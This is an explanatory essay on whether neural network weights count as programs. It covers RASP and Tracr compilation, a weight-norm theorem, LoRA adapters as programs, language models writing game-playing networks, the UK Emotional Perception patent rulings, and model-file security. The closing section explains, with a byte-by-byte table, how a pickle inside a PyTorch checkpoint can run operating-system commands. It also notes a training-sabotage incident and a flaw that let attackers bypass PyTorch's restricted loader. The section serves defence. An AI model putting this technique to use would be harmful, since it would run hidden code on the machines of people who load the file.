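The idea of writing programs into a network's weights dates back to at least 1994, when a system called KBANN turned a set of logical rules into a network's connections and starting weights (Lehmann, 2026, *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*). *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) extended the idea to language models by introducing a small programming language called RASP. RASP contains only operations that the layers of a *transformer*, the type of network behind GPT-2, can perform on all positions of a text at once. *What Algorithms can Transformers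 Learn?* (2023) describes it as a language for specifying a transformer's weights in a form that people can read.

Two operations do most of the work. *Select* picks, for each position, which positions to look at, and *aggregate* averages some value over them. Three lines are enough to compute what share of the text so far consists of the letter x:

```
is_x   = (tokens == "x")
so_far = select(indices, indices, <=)
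share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text a x x b, the first line gives 0, 1, 1, 0. The second line picks, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages the first line's values over the positions picked, which gives 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2.

To turn this into weights, suppose the network represents each position as a row of four numbers with a single 1, so that position 3 is 0, 0, 1, 0. Attention computes a score for every pair of positions by multiplying their two rows with a block of weights. With rows of this kind, the score for a pair is simply one entry of the block, so a compiler can write the second line of the program straight into it:

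| Current position | Score for 1 | Score for 2 | Score for 3 | Score for 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |

Attention then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives shares that add up to 1. At position 3, the first three positions get a third each and the fourth gets almost nothing. Averaging 0, 1, 1, 0 with these shares gives 2/3. The first line of the program becomes a weight of 1 for the token x and 0 for every other token.

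If the programmer changes <= to >=, the 100s below the diagonal of the block move above it. The program then outputs 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 0, which are the fractions of x's from each position to the end. The inference code does the same arithmetic in both cases, and the processor uses the 100s as operands. A reader who has the source can still identify the weights that represent "<=".

*Tracr* (2023) presents the Tracr compiler, which automatically translates RASP programs into network weights. It writes the selections into attention weights and, as *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) explains, builds a lookup table for any function with a limited set of possible inputs. Its developers wanted networks with known workings so that researchers could check whether their analysis methods give correct results. They do not expect anyone to compile a full language model this way,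 because RASP is too limited and the resulting networks are inefficient.

### The smallest weights and the shortest program

A compiler shows that some programs can be encoded in weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that every program can be encoded in the weights of one class of networks, and worked out how large those weights have to be.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(s) of a string s is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints s on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a typical string of a million coin flips needs a program about as long as itself. The *weight norm* measures the total size of a network's weights. In its simplest version it is the sum of their absolute values, though the theorem also covers the sum of squares and higher powers. Let N(s) be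 the smallest norm with which a network can print s. Then, for the simplest version,

N(s) ≈ δ · K(s) / log₂ K(s)

where δ is the smallest step between two allowed weight values. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(s) grows. The same relation holds for a function, with K as the length of the shortest program that computes it.

The theorem assumes a *looped* transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly and gains one position of working memory at each step, so it can run for as long as a computation needs. The weights must also be multiples of δ and stay below a fixed maximum.

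The first half of the proof turns a network into a program. Every non-zero weight adds at least δ to the norm, so a network with a small norm has few non-zero weights. A program can list each one's value and location, followed by a fixed piece of code that simulates the network. With n non-zero weights, a location takes about log₂ n bits, so the whole program takes about n · log₂ n bits. The shortest program for s cannot be longer than this, which sets a minimum for n.

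The second half turns a program into a network. It stores the shortest program for s, as a string of bits, in a large block of weights that are nearly all zero. The locations of the non-zero weights encode the bits, and because there are many possible locations, each non-zero weight can store about log₂ K(s) bits. A comparatively small group of other weights reads the block entry by entry and simulates a universal machine that runs the program. This network clearly has a program in its weights, which other weights decode and execute much as a universal machine's rules decode and execute the description on its tape.

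The formula becomes accurate only for very long programs. For a million-bit program, it gives about 50,000 non-zero weights of size δ, but the layout in Musat's proof needs about 375,000.

As Musat acknowledges, the theorem does not show that training finds short programs, even though training usually includes *weight decay*, a small pull on every weight towards zero. The theorem concerns the smallest weights that exist, not the weights that training reaches. Most current language models are also not looped in the required sense, although models that write out intermediate steps before answering can reuse their layers in a similar way. Even a network with the smallest possible norm might hold a very long program, because a function such as continuing English text may not have a short one.

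### Adapters as programs for a fixed model

RASP and Musat's construction start from an exact program, whereas Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, start from a description in plain English. They focus on what they call fuzzy functions, which people find easy to describe but hard to reduce to rules, such as deciding whether a message is urgent or repairing a badly formatted data file.

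Their system uses three language models. The first, with 4 billion weights, rewrites the user's description as a clear statement of the task with a few examples. The second, of the same size, reads both and produces an adapter. The third, Qwen3 0.6B from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 0.6 billion weights and never changes. To run the function, software attaches the adapter to this third model and puts the task statement in front of the user's input. Zhang and colleagues call the first two models a compiler and the third an interpreter. The program consists of the adapter and the task statement.

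The adapter is a common type called *LoRA*. For each block W of the small model's weights, it supplies two thin blocks, A and B, and the model computes with W + B·A instead of W. The shorter side of A and B is 64 here, so if W is 1,000 by 1,000, A and B have 128,000 weights together, compared with a million in W. The adapter for one function has about 38.5 million weights, roughly 6 per cent as many as the small model.

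The compiler produces these by mixing ready-made patterns, 64 for each kind of block. The patterns were fixed when the compiler was trained, so it sets only the proportions of the mix. With 28 layers, seven kinds of block per layer and separate proportions for A and B, this comes to about 25,000 numbers per function.

Zhang and colleagues trained the second model on ten million examples generated by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On descriptions that were not in the training data, the small model with its adapters gave exactly the expected answer 73.78 per cent of the time. Given only the description, it was right 9.84 per cent of the time. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights, also given only the description, scored 68.70 per cent and used about fifty times as much memory. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, the small model with adapters no longer led, scoring 50.68 per cent against the Qwen3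 model's 51.85.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their adapters with generated Python code. They sampled 100 descriptions, with four test cases each, and the Python failed all four cases for 33 of them. On those 33 descriptions, the adapters passed 63.6 per cent of the test cases. Because the comparison covers only descriptions where the code had failed, it shows that adapters can handle some functions that are hard to write as code, but not that they are better overall.

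The compiled function is called a "program" because of how people use the file. It takes up about 23 megabytes, and developers can save, version and distribute it and call it from Python in two lines, as they would with a Python module. Its behaviour is encoded in weights instead of source code, and the small model serves as a fixed runtime, like a bytecode interpreter.

This is a good description of the workflow, but people also save, version and distribute images and tax tables, which aren't programs. The equation that Zhang and colleagues give for the system has the same form as the formal definition of an interpreter, but multiplying by 3 also satisfies that definition. The results are a better argument, because one fixed model performs hundreds of kinds of task depending on the adapter. But a wide range of tasks is not enough to make the adapters programs, and we can't tell from accuracy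 figures whether particular parts of an adapter select particular operations, as the 100s do in the RASP example.

*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) keeps the file format and the small model but trains the adapter on examples. Larger models read the description and write a few thousand examples of correct behaviour. The system starts from the adapter that the fast compiler predicts, then improves it with 100 steps of gradient descent on these examples. This takes 50.9 seconds instead of 3.5. On a set of hard descriptions, a language model judge accepted 83.6 per cent of its answers and 22.4 per cent of the fast compiler's. The set contains only descriptions on which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, so the gap is larger than it would be on typical tasks.

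The resulting functions work as parts of ordinary software. One website assistant combines 30 of them with conventional code, which handles exact steps such as search and branching.

In this second system, "compiling" is training. If its output is a program because of how people store and run it, then so is any adapter trained in the usual way, and it is hard to see why a full set of weights would not be one too. This use of "program" does not distinguish weights that someone deliberately programmed from weights that training produced.

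### A game-playing network written in one reply

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that a general-purpose language model can write a network's weights itself. They use the term *weight-space programming* for reading, writing and editing weights. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write networks that play miniature versions of three old video games.

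Astra wrote the weights of a neural network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out bricks. The network had 600 inputs, two layers of 32 hidden units and 6 outputs, for a total of 20,486 weights, all initially zero. Astra wrote the weights in a single reply, without running any code, and the network averaged 517 points over 1,000 games. A network of the same shape scored 25 points after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error.

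The difference is weak evidence against training. Honnibal (2026) points out in *'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that the written networks beat this longest-trained baseline only on Breakout. They lost by 53 to 89 on Seaquest and by 53 to 55 on Asterix. The Breakout baseline was also probably poor. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* in which well-tuned PPO scored about 679 on Breakout, although the scoring may have differed.

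Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London repeated the writing experiment over three days. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check that Astra was not recalling a network from its training data, they also asked it to write networks for two new versions of the game, one mirrored left to right and one upside down. These averaged 515, while the network for the standard game scored almost nothing on either version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also wrote working networks, but in five of nine runs it reached its output limit before writing any weights.

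Astra's Breakout network has only 815 non-zero weights and ignores the bricks. It uses 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. Two track the direction of the ball, and four predict the column where it will land. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Its incoming weights are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its units act as on/off switches.

Goworek and colleagues then had Astra and Opus 5.5 each translate the weights back into Python. The models had the weights, the architecture and the rules of the game, and could analyse the numbers with code, but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Over 1,000 games, both programs and the network had the same average score, 502.9. The method also worked on three weaker Breakout networks that other models had written, and the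 translated programs reproduced those networks' mistakes.

This is strong evidence that the network holds a program. The recovered code is short, agrees with the design Astra had described, and matches the network's behaviour state by state. It also gives intermediate results, such as the landing column, that specific units compute. Roth's network, with its single block W, lacked these.

### Written weights compared with ordinary code

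Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes the Breakout result as compiling a hand-designed program, and notes that Takehi and colleagues had not tested the same strategy written as ordinary code. Goworek and colleagues made that comparison, and every model they tested scored higher with a Python program than with a network. Astra's networks scored between half and two-thirds as much as its programs. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored about 31. Models could therefore plan a good strategy before they could express it in weights.

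Lehmann tested whether models could write neural networks that play games. The test used 20 families of unpublished games, so that the models could not know them from their training data. The writing model read a game's source code, with some levels removed, and produced a network to play the removed levels. When Lehmann fixed the architecture at 57,289 weights, the four strongest models' networks succeeded in 33 to 56 per cent of attempts. When the models designed the architecture themselves, their networks succeeded in 68 to 90 per cent. The same models' Python programs succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent.

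Lehmann describes these self-designed networks as programs in network form. Ninety-three per cent of their weights are exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. Units compute logical operations such as AND by multiplying two values. Whenever a model's first attempt at a network solved at least half of a game's levels, its first attempt at a Python program did too. This is consistent with the models working out a program and then encoding it, although Lehmann notes that any output format harder than Python could give the same pattern.

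Both sets of games suit this method because a few rules are enough to play them, but nobody knows a short set of rules for recognising handwritten digits well. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a digit network under the same conditions, with no access to the images. Its three networks averaged 49.6 per cent correct. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82.0 per cent, and a network of the same shape trained on 60,000 images gets 96.7 per cent.

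The low score is partly due to the lack of feedback. Toumbourou (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, let Claude Fable 5.2 revise a different digit network over 50 rounds. After each round, the model received a report of the network's errors on 10,000 training images. The rules forbade fitting or searching for weights automatically. Three runs reached between 88 and 91 per cent, about as good as 50 steps of ordinary training. The model spent nearly half of the rounds taking measurements from the images, then built its classifier from them. The information that improved the network therefore came from data, as in training, and not from a program that the model already knew.

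### Programs that edit trained weights

Changing an existing network requires some understanding of weights that nobody designed. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for weight-space programming, found that models can write control policies from blank weights but lack the precision to repair faults in trained networks.

Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCode*, have the language model write ordinary code that does the editing. The code reads a trained network's weights W and some information I about a new ability, and returns new weights:

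W′ = p(W, I)

Claude Opus 5.5 writes the program p and can test up to eight candidates per session. The program may measure how the network responds to inputs but may not use gradient descent. The edited network runs without the language model or p.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues used a small transformer that turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. During training, the word "jump" had appeared only on its own, and the network got none of the longer commands with "jump" right. A program then changed 257 weights, setting the row of numbers that represents "jump" to the average of the rows for "walk", "look" and "run", and adding weights to the output for the jumping action. The network then got 99.8 per cent of these commands right, and its answers to the old commands did not change. Gradient training on newly generated examples reached 99.6 per cent but changed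 152,718 weights.

Another program made an image classifier more resistant to noise. It was built by measuring how noise shifts the values inside the network, then turning hidden units that did almost nothing on clean images into gates. When a value moves in the direction typical of noise, the gate opens and subtracts the shift. Like the unit h2 in the XOR network, each gate pairs a condition with an effect, and it was deliberately written into a trained network.

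Li and colleagues ran ten such programs, unchanged, on five other classifiers that had the same architecture but were trained separately. The programs kept between 83 and 110 per cent of their original gains on average. Copying the changed numbers from the first network to the others gave almost no gain, because separately trained networks can do similar things with different weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several changes to weights that leave a network's function exactly the same. The simplest is reordering the hidden units. For example, the XOR list 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2 and the list 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, −2, 1 differ only in which unit comes first. A layer of 32 units has more than 10³⁵ possible orders.

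So in WeightCode, p is a program in the ordinary sense, and the edit is its output for a particular network. Only p carries over from one network to another.

### From written weights to trained ones

Since weights can hold a program, and trained networks often behave sensibly, some people conclude that training also writes programs, which are just harder to read. The Breakout networks allow a direct comparison between weights that a model wrote and weights from training:

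| Breakout network | Non-zero weights | Median size | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 4% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 6% | 30 | 108 |
| Trained with PPO | Nearly all | 0.08 | Below 9 |

The figures are from Goworek and colleagues, and the medians for the written networks exclude zeros. Written and trained networks look very different. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) describes written weights that steer a real tractor and makes the same contrast. In a trained controller, every weight is in use, and no one can explain why any given weight has its value.

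Dense weights do not rule out a program, however. The single block W in Roth's network came from one, and training might likewise produce a short program spread over many weights. The table shows that such a program would be much harder to find than Astra's, but it cannot show that none exists.

Lehmann's experiments provide better evidence, because they compare written and learned weights in the same architecture. When Lehmann trained networks on the levels that the writing models had seen, the networks solved at most 11 per cent of the attempts at new levels. That comparison favours the writing models, which could read the game's rules in its source code. But networks trained on all the levels, including the test levels, solved 90 per cent. When Lehmann then swapped the colours of the objects, which does not affect the rules, the trained networks' score fell to 26 per cent, while the score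 of the networks written by Astra did not fall. A short general program existed for these games, and the architecture had room for at least part of it, but training found weights whose solutions depended on the colours. More varied training data might have prevented this, although the networks that Lehmann trained with shuffled colours mostly failed to learn even their training levels.

Training also seems unlikely to reach weights like the written ones. Lehmann continued training written networks with PPO. They solved about half of their attempts before this training and 4 per cent at the first check afterwards. Random changes of the same size did as much damage. Networks trained from scratch on an architecture that Astra had designed for itself solved about 1 per cent of attempts, partly because units built to act as hard switches have no slope for gradient descent to follow. In an older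 example that Lehmann cites, a very small network can compute the Game of Life, a cellular automaton, without error, but networks of that size rarely learn to do so.

Another approach is to restrict a network so that training can only produce something readable. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes such a transformer, whose trained weights convert directly into Python. Training found programs for some tasks but struggled to find short ones. Unrestricted networks match known programs to varying degrees. *Thinking Like Transformers* compared RASP programs with transformers trained on the same tasks. The programs helped predict how many layers the transformers needed, but for reversing a sequence, the trained attention only partly matched the program's pattern.

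The best evidence on the other side is the "jump" experiment. The network already had a general way of combining "walk", "look" and "run" with words like "twice". Changing 257 weights was enough because this method also worked for "jump" once its row of numbers resembled theirs. Training had therefore produced a part that works like a procedure with an interchangeable input. The repeated success of the image programs suggests that separately trained networks also have some parts in common. But the commands in the "jump" experiment come from a short grammar written by people, so there was a compact procedure to learn. The learned procedure was also incomplete, since the network could not apply it to "jump" until someone edited the weights.

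No comparable grammar is known for most of what a large language model does. Its weights might contain many small procedures of this kind alongside a large amount of stored detail, and the shortest program that matches its behaviour might be nearly as long as the weight file. To show that a trained network has a much shorter equivalent, someone would have to recover a short program that gives the same outputs, as Goworek and colleagues did for Breakout. Astra examined the weights of small networks that they had trained themselves and worked out where objects appear on the board, but mostly missed the rules of the game.

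## The UK patent courts on whether a neural network is a set of instructions

Between 2023 and 2026, three UK courts had to decide whether a neural network is a "program for a computer". The dispute was about a patent, which lets its owner stop other people from using an invention for a limited period. The European Patent Convention, a treaty signed in 1973, provides for patents in all fields of technology, but its Article 52 lists things that do not count as inventions, including mathematical methods, works of art, business schemes and "programs for computers". The article excludes them only "as such", so an invention can contain a program and still qualify. The Patents Act 1977 puts the same rule into UK law. Neither text defines a program, so the courts had to decide what the word means.

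The company Emotional Perception AI applied for a UK patent on a system that recommends music and other media. The system learns from pairs of tracks with written descriptions, such as "happy and exciting" or "sad and relaxing". One neural network turns each description into a list of numbers, which acts as a position in a space where similar descriptions are close together. A second network gives each track a position in another space, based on measurable properties such as tempo, tone and loudness. Training adjusts the second network's weights until the distance between two tracks matches the distance between their descriptions as closely as possible. The weights then stay fixed, and the second network can place a new track by its sound alone. The system recommends tracks with nearby positions.

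In June 2022 Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office, refused the application. He reasoned that the programmer sets the problem and the training method, the network builds a model within those limits, and the result is still only a computer program. The company appealed, and the Comptroller General of Patents, who heads the office, opposed the appeal.

### The High Court: a network that follows no program

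The company won in November 2023. The hearing had not made clear what the computer was or where the program was, so the judge asked both sides for further written answers (Sir Anthony Mann, 2023, *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*). In the Comptroller's answer, counsel conceded that a *hardware network*, a box of electronics whose physical components act as the units and connections, contained no program to which the exclusion could apply, although it was a computer.

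Mann thought that what a machine does makes it a computer, so a computer could exist without a program. Counsel had given no reason for the concession, and Mann suggested one, which was that the box works according to what it has learned rather than carrying out instructions that a person laid down in advance.

Most networks, however, run as software on ordinary computers. The company argued that this software only creates the network, which exists at a layer above it and applies its own weights. Mann agreed that the simulated network operates "at a different level (albeit metaphorically)" and in the same way as the hardware, so if the hardware network runs no program, neither does the simulated one.

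Both sides accepted that training involves a program, but Mann considered it a subsidiary part of what the company wanted to patent. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Emotionally Yours*, programming on this view ends with choices such as the training objective and the learning algorithm. Mann added that the application would have succeeded even if a program had been involved, because selecting and sending a suitable file was a technical effect outside the computer. Eight days after the judgment, the UK Intellectual Property Office announced an immediate change of practice in *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)* (2023).

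Mann correctly placed a simulated network and the software beneath it at different levels, but this does not show that the weights are not a program. Java bytecode and its virtual machine are also at different levels, and bytecode is a program. Mann based his conclusion that the weights are not a program on the concession, without deciding whether it was correct, and on the absence of a human author. Boult Wade Tennant, a firm of patent attorneys, criticised the ruling for treating a program as a series of "if-then-else" steps that people write, when many styles of programming do not fit that pattern.

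### The Court of Appeal: the weights as the program

On appeal the Comptroller dropped the concession and argued that every network is a programmable computer, with its weights as the program. The Court of Appeal accepted this in July 2024. Lord Justice Birss (2024), in *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited*, defined a computer as "a machine which processes information" and a program as "a set of instructions for a computer to do something". A network processes information, so by this definition it is a computer, whether it is built from electronics or simulated. Because loading different weights into the same machine makes it process information differently, Birss concluded that the weights are instructions to the machine and therefore its program.

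The company had proposed a narrower definition, under which a program is a series of logical "if-then" statements written by a human programmer. It argued that a programmer must understand the solution to a problem before writing a program for it, whereas training finds weights for problems that people cannot solve in this way. Birss answered that a compiler, not a person, produces the machine code that ordinary computers run, and that the law has no reason to treat instructions differently according to who or what made them. He also considered it irrelevant how difficult the problem was and whether anyone could change the instructions later. The chips in payment cards and washing machines have fixed programs, but the program can still be distinguished from the chip.

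According to a report of the hearing by Mewburn Ellis, another firm of patent attorneys, the company also argued that a trained network is a composite whole that cannot be divided into a computer (the units and connections) and a program (the weights). Birss did divide it this way, noting in support that people can copy the weights from one trained network into another network of the same kind, which can then do the task without any training.

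The company lost the appeal. In Birss's view, a recommendation was better because the listener would probably like the song, which is a matter of taste and not a technical effect.

When the case went to the Supreme Court, the Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys and the IP Federation submitted a joint brief against this reasoning (CIPA, 2025). They pointed out that a basic oven also processes information, because it compares the temperature inside with the one the cook has set and switches the heating on or off. By Birss's definition, the oven is a computer. A smartphone may run two networks on the same chip, one to blur the background of photographs and another to recognise its owner's face, and nobody would call the two networks two computers.

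The brief's other main objection was that weights contain no *opcodes*, the parts of instructions that specify operations. CIPA applied the same reasoning to hardware networks, where the weights may be physical properties of the components. The resistance of a part in a radio affects what the radio does, but it is not a program.

The oven is a good counterexample to the definition of a computer, but the objection about opcodes matters more, because it would still apply if Birss had defined a computer correctly. Birss calls the weights instructions because different weights make the machine behave differently. Changing the wage rates in a payroll computer, or the 3 in a device that multiplies by 3, also makes the machine behave differently, so this reason does not distinguish weights from any other stored constant.

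### The Supreme Court: the whole network as the program

Five judges heard the final appeal in July 2025 and gave a unanimous judgment on 11 February 2026. Lords Briggs and Leggatt (2026), in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents*, agreed with Birss that the exclusion applies to neural networks but reached that result by a different route:

1. A computer is a physical machine that performs computations. Birss's definition is too broad because it includes ovens, smoke detectors and jukeboxes. But a computer does not need a central processing unit (CPU), the part of an ordinary computer that executes instructions one after another. Analogue computers did not work in that way, and neither do quantum computers. The Convention's terms should leave room for new technology.
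2. A program is a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to manipulate data in a desired way.
3. A network is abstract. It consists of an arrangement of artificial neurons with their connections, weights, biases and *activation functions*, such as the max(0, x) in the XOR example. The same network can run on an ordinary computer, an FPGA or a specially designed chip, so it is not identical with any of them. It makes no sense to treat the hardware version as the real network and the software version as an imitation.
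4. Any machine that runs a network is working as a computer, because it computes an output from the input.
5. The network makes that machine process data in a particular way to produce a desired result. It is therefore a set of instructions, and so a program for a computer.

To support the first two points, counsel described how people used to program analogue computers by wiring up components on a patch panel to solve a particular equation, Marks & Clerk reported from the hearing. Counsel called the comparison with configuring a neural network "very, very close". Wiring a patch panel resembles the way ENIAC's users plugged cables. Operators of analogue computers also set the constants of the equation, often by turning dials, so the comparison covers the weights as well as the connections.

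Briggs and Leggatt then rejected several possible distinctions between a network and ordinary software. Many conventional programs work in parallel, as a network's neurons do. Training produces the weights automatically, but programs such as compilers commonly generate other programs. Nobody can predict the weights before training, but the initial network, the training data and the training procedure determine them. Building the weights permanently into a circuit makes no difference either. The Court of Appeal had held in Gale that putting a program in read-only memory does not change its nature. By this reasoning, the language model built into the circuits of the Taalas HC1 is also a program.

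Gale shows only that a program is still a program when fixed in hardware. The argument that a network is a program in the first place depends on the fifth step, which the court states briefly.

### Does the definition cover any formula?

The earlier formula for house prices meets every part of the Supreme Court's definition of a program for a computer. It multiplies the floor area and the number of bedrooms by fixed numbers and adds a fixed amount, and a computer can follow it to turn data about a house into a desired result. Briggs and Leggatt do not discuss such cases, but nothing in their reasoning excludes this one. They describe a network, following Thorpe, as an abstract model that applies a series of mathematical operations to a numerical input, and the formula is a much smaller model of the same kind.

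This consequence is easier to accept than it may seem, because someone who types the formula into a spreadsheet has told the computer to carry out two multiplications and two additions on particular values, which is a small program by ordinary standards. The three numbers alone specify no operations. Under the Supreme Court's definition, "multiply by 3" is therefore a program and the number 3 is not, which avoids the objection to Birss's reasoning.

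CIPA's brief contains another possible objection, that a network is "akin to a function". Strictly, a function only pairs each input with an output. Many different programs can compute the same function, so a function is not itself a set of instructions. But a network's architecture also determines which sums the machine must compute and which results go into the next layer. This is a good reason to accept the fifth step, although the judgment does not give it.

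One argument in the judgment is weaker. The company claimed that a network contains no stored instructions even when it runs on an ordinary computer. Briggs and Leggatt replied that this must be wrong because an ordinary computer can only work by executing coded instructions. They are right that the system contains instructions, but so does a computer displaying a photograph. When a network runs on an ordinary computer, the instructions are in the inference code. The judgment records CIPA's argument that weights are data, but does not separately address the point about opcodes.

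A definition of a program that covers simple formulas causes little trouble in patent law. Mathematical methods are on the same list of exclusions, so the judges did not need to draw an exact line between a formula and a program. Thorpe thought that a network in the abstract was a mathematical method. Birss doubted that the company could have avoided that exclusion even if the weights had not been a program, and cited a European Patent Office decision that a neural network relates to both programs and mathematical methods.

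### The weights or the network?

The two appeal courts both found a program, but disagreed about where the computer ends and the program begins. Birss treated the network without its weights as the computer. When a model runs on a GPU, that would make the GPU and the inference code together something like a virtual machine, with the weight file as its bytecode. Briggs and Leggatt treated the GPU as the computer and the network as the program. Their view is closer to specialisation, which fixes the weights inside the inference code. The weights are then part of the program, like the constants in a formula, whether or not a weight selects an operation.

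The Supreme Court also pointed out that the weights do not determine a network's output alone. The output depends on the number of layers, the number of neurons in each, the connections between them and the activation function. The XOR network shows why this matters. If the code leaves out max(0, x) and passes the sums on unchanged, the weights for XOR give

(a + b) − 2·(a + b − 1) = 2 − (a + b)

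The output is now 2 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 0 when both are 1, which is not XOR. On the Supreme Court's account, the weight files of a model such as Kimi K3 are therefore an incomplete program without a description of the architecture. Weights alone might still be a program, since a Python script also depends on the rules of Python for its meaning. But the example is a good reason to count the architecture as part of what determines the model's behaviour.

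This contrast may overstate how clearly the judgment rejects Birss's conclusion about weights. Briggs and Leggatt write that the instructions "include the weights and biases", and they agree with Birss's reasons for calling the weights a program, but apply them to every element of the network. They do not say whether a weight file with no architecture would count as a program, which they did not need to decide because the company was trying to patent a complete system.

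### What the Supreme Court decided

Although the Supreme Court held that the network is a program, the company won its appeal. Since 2006, UK courts had used a four-step test from the Aerotel case, which asked what the inventor had contributed to human knowledge and whether that contribution lay wholly in excluded matter. In 2021 the European Patent Office's Enlarged Board of Appeal approved a different approach, "any hardware", under which a patent application that involves any physical hardware, however ordinary, is not for a program "as such". The Supreme Court adopted this approach and found that the application was for an invention, because a network can run only on hardware and the application also mentioned a database, a communications network and a user's device.

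The court set aside Thorpe's decision and sent the case back to the patent office without granting a patent. The office must first take an "intermediate step", which filters out any features that do not contribute to the technical character of the invention as a whole, and then decide whether the invention is new and not obvious. The judges declined to apply the filter themselves because the parties had made no detailed arguments about it. The company may still fail at this stage, since a board of the European Patent Office has held, in a case about obviousness, that the quality of a song recommendation is not a technical effect.

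In *Emotional perception reaches the top*, the law firm CMS, which represented CIPA and the IP Federation, welcomed the closer agreement with European practice but noted that the intermediate step remains uncertain. The UK Intellectual Property Office withdrew its guidance on AI inventions, including *Scenarios applying the guidelines for examining patent applications for AI*.

The Supreme Court was defining a phrase in one treaty, and some of its reasons apply only there. Briggs and Leggatt read "program" broadly because patent law has to deal with new technology, which supports a legal rule but is not evidence about what a machine does with weights. They also limited their conclusion to networks "of the kind with which this appeal is concerned". The courts did not hear some technical arguments that would matter in another setting. Birss observed that a specialist might raise von Neumann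 architecture or the difference between neural networks and Turing machines, but neither side had.

Facts that the patent courts set aside may matter in other areas of law. Birss called it irrelevant how a program came into being, but copyright normally depends on who created a work and how. Briggs and Leggatt approved a European decision that a network still counts as a program when its programmer does not understand what the individual weights mean. That lack of understanding can still matter outside the law, for example to an engineer who has to check a model before release and has no way to read the program.

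## What can be found out by inspecting weights

Someone who downloads a model from a stranger takes two risks. Opening the file might run hidden code on their computer, and the model might later behave in ways that its publisher did not disclose. Engineers have designed file formats around the distinction between program and data, which is very useful for addressing the first risk but much less useful for the second.

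### Files that run code when they load

PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, has long saved models with *pickle*, Python's standard method for turning objects into bytes and back. Comments in Python's source code describe a pickle as a program for a virtual machine. The file is a sequence of opcodes, some with operands, and the machine carries out each opcode once, in order. Like the small virtual machine that computed XOR, it works on a pile of items. Most opcodes only put a number or text on the pile, or gather several items into a list, until the saved object is complete.

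Two opcodes can do much more. GLOBAL fetches a function by name from any Python module, and REDUCE calls it. The blog post *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* demonstrates this with a pickle of 23 bytes:

| Bytes in the file | Opcode | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| c, then "os" and "system" | GLOBAL | Puts a function that runs operating-system commands on the pile |
| ( | MARK | Puts a marker on the pile |
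| S, then "ls /" | STRING | Puts the text "ls /" on the pile |
| t | TUPLE | Gathers everything above the marker into a list of inputs |
| R | REDUCE | Calls the function with those inputs |
| . | STOP | Stops and returns the top item |

This command harmlessly lists the files in the computer's top folder, but different text could delete them. In version 2.3, Python's developers dropped any claim that strangers' pickles were safe to load, and Python's *pickle* documentation page warns users to load only data they trust.

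The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so a pickle would not be software by Santora's definition of software as logic with control flow. Yet a pickle can erase a disk. It passes the operations test, because an S makes the machine store text and an R makes it call a function. The operations test is the one that matters for security, since whoever writes the file chooses what the reader's computer does.

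The weights in a PyTorch file are raw numbers, not instructions. The file also contains a pickle, which rebuilds the list of tensors. An attacker can add a function call to the pickle and leave every weight unchanged, so that the model works normally while the added code does damage. *BC-Breaking Change*, by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, gives the example of an intern at ByteDance who attacked training on a large cluster by putting such code into saved models.

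Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch's loading function has by default used a restricted pickle machine, which imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list (PyTorch, 2025). Those functions are enough to rebuild ordinary tensors. A pickle loaded this way is closer to configuration, since it can only choose among operations that PyTorch's developers allow. Files that contain whole Python objects no longer load unless the user approves the objects or switches the protection off.

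The restriction has proved hard to enforce. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), an April advisory, reported that an attacker could still run code through the restricted machine. A later record, OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), reports that the machine did not check that the opcodes for adding dictionary entries were applied only to dictionaries. It also did not check that a tensor had as many values as the file declared. A malicious file could exploit either gap to corrupt memory, and possibly to run code. According to Debian's report of what appears to be the same flaw, PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it.

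### A format with nothing to execute

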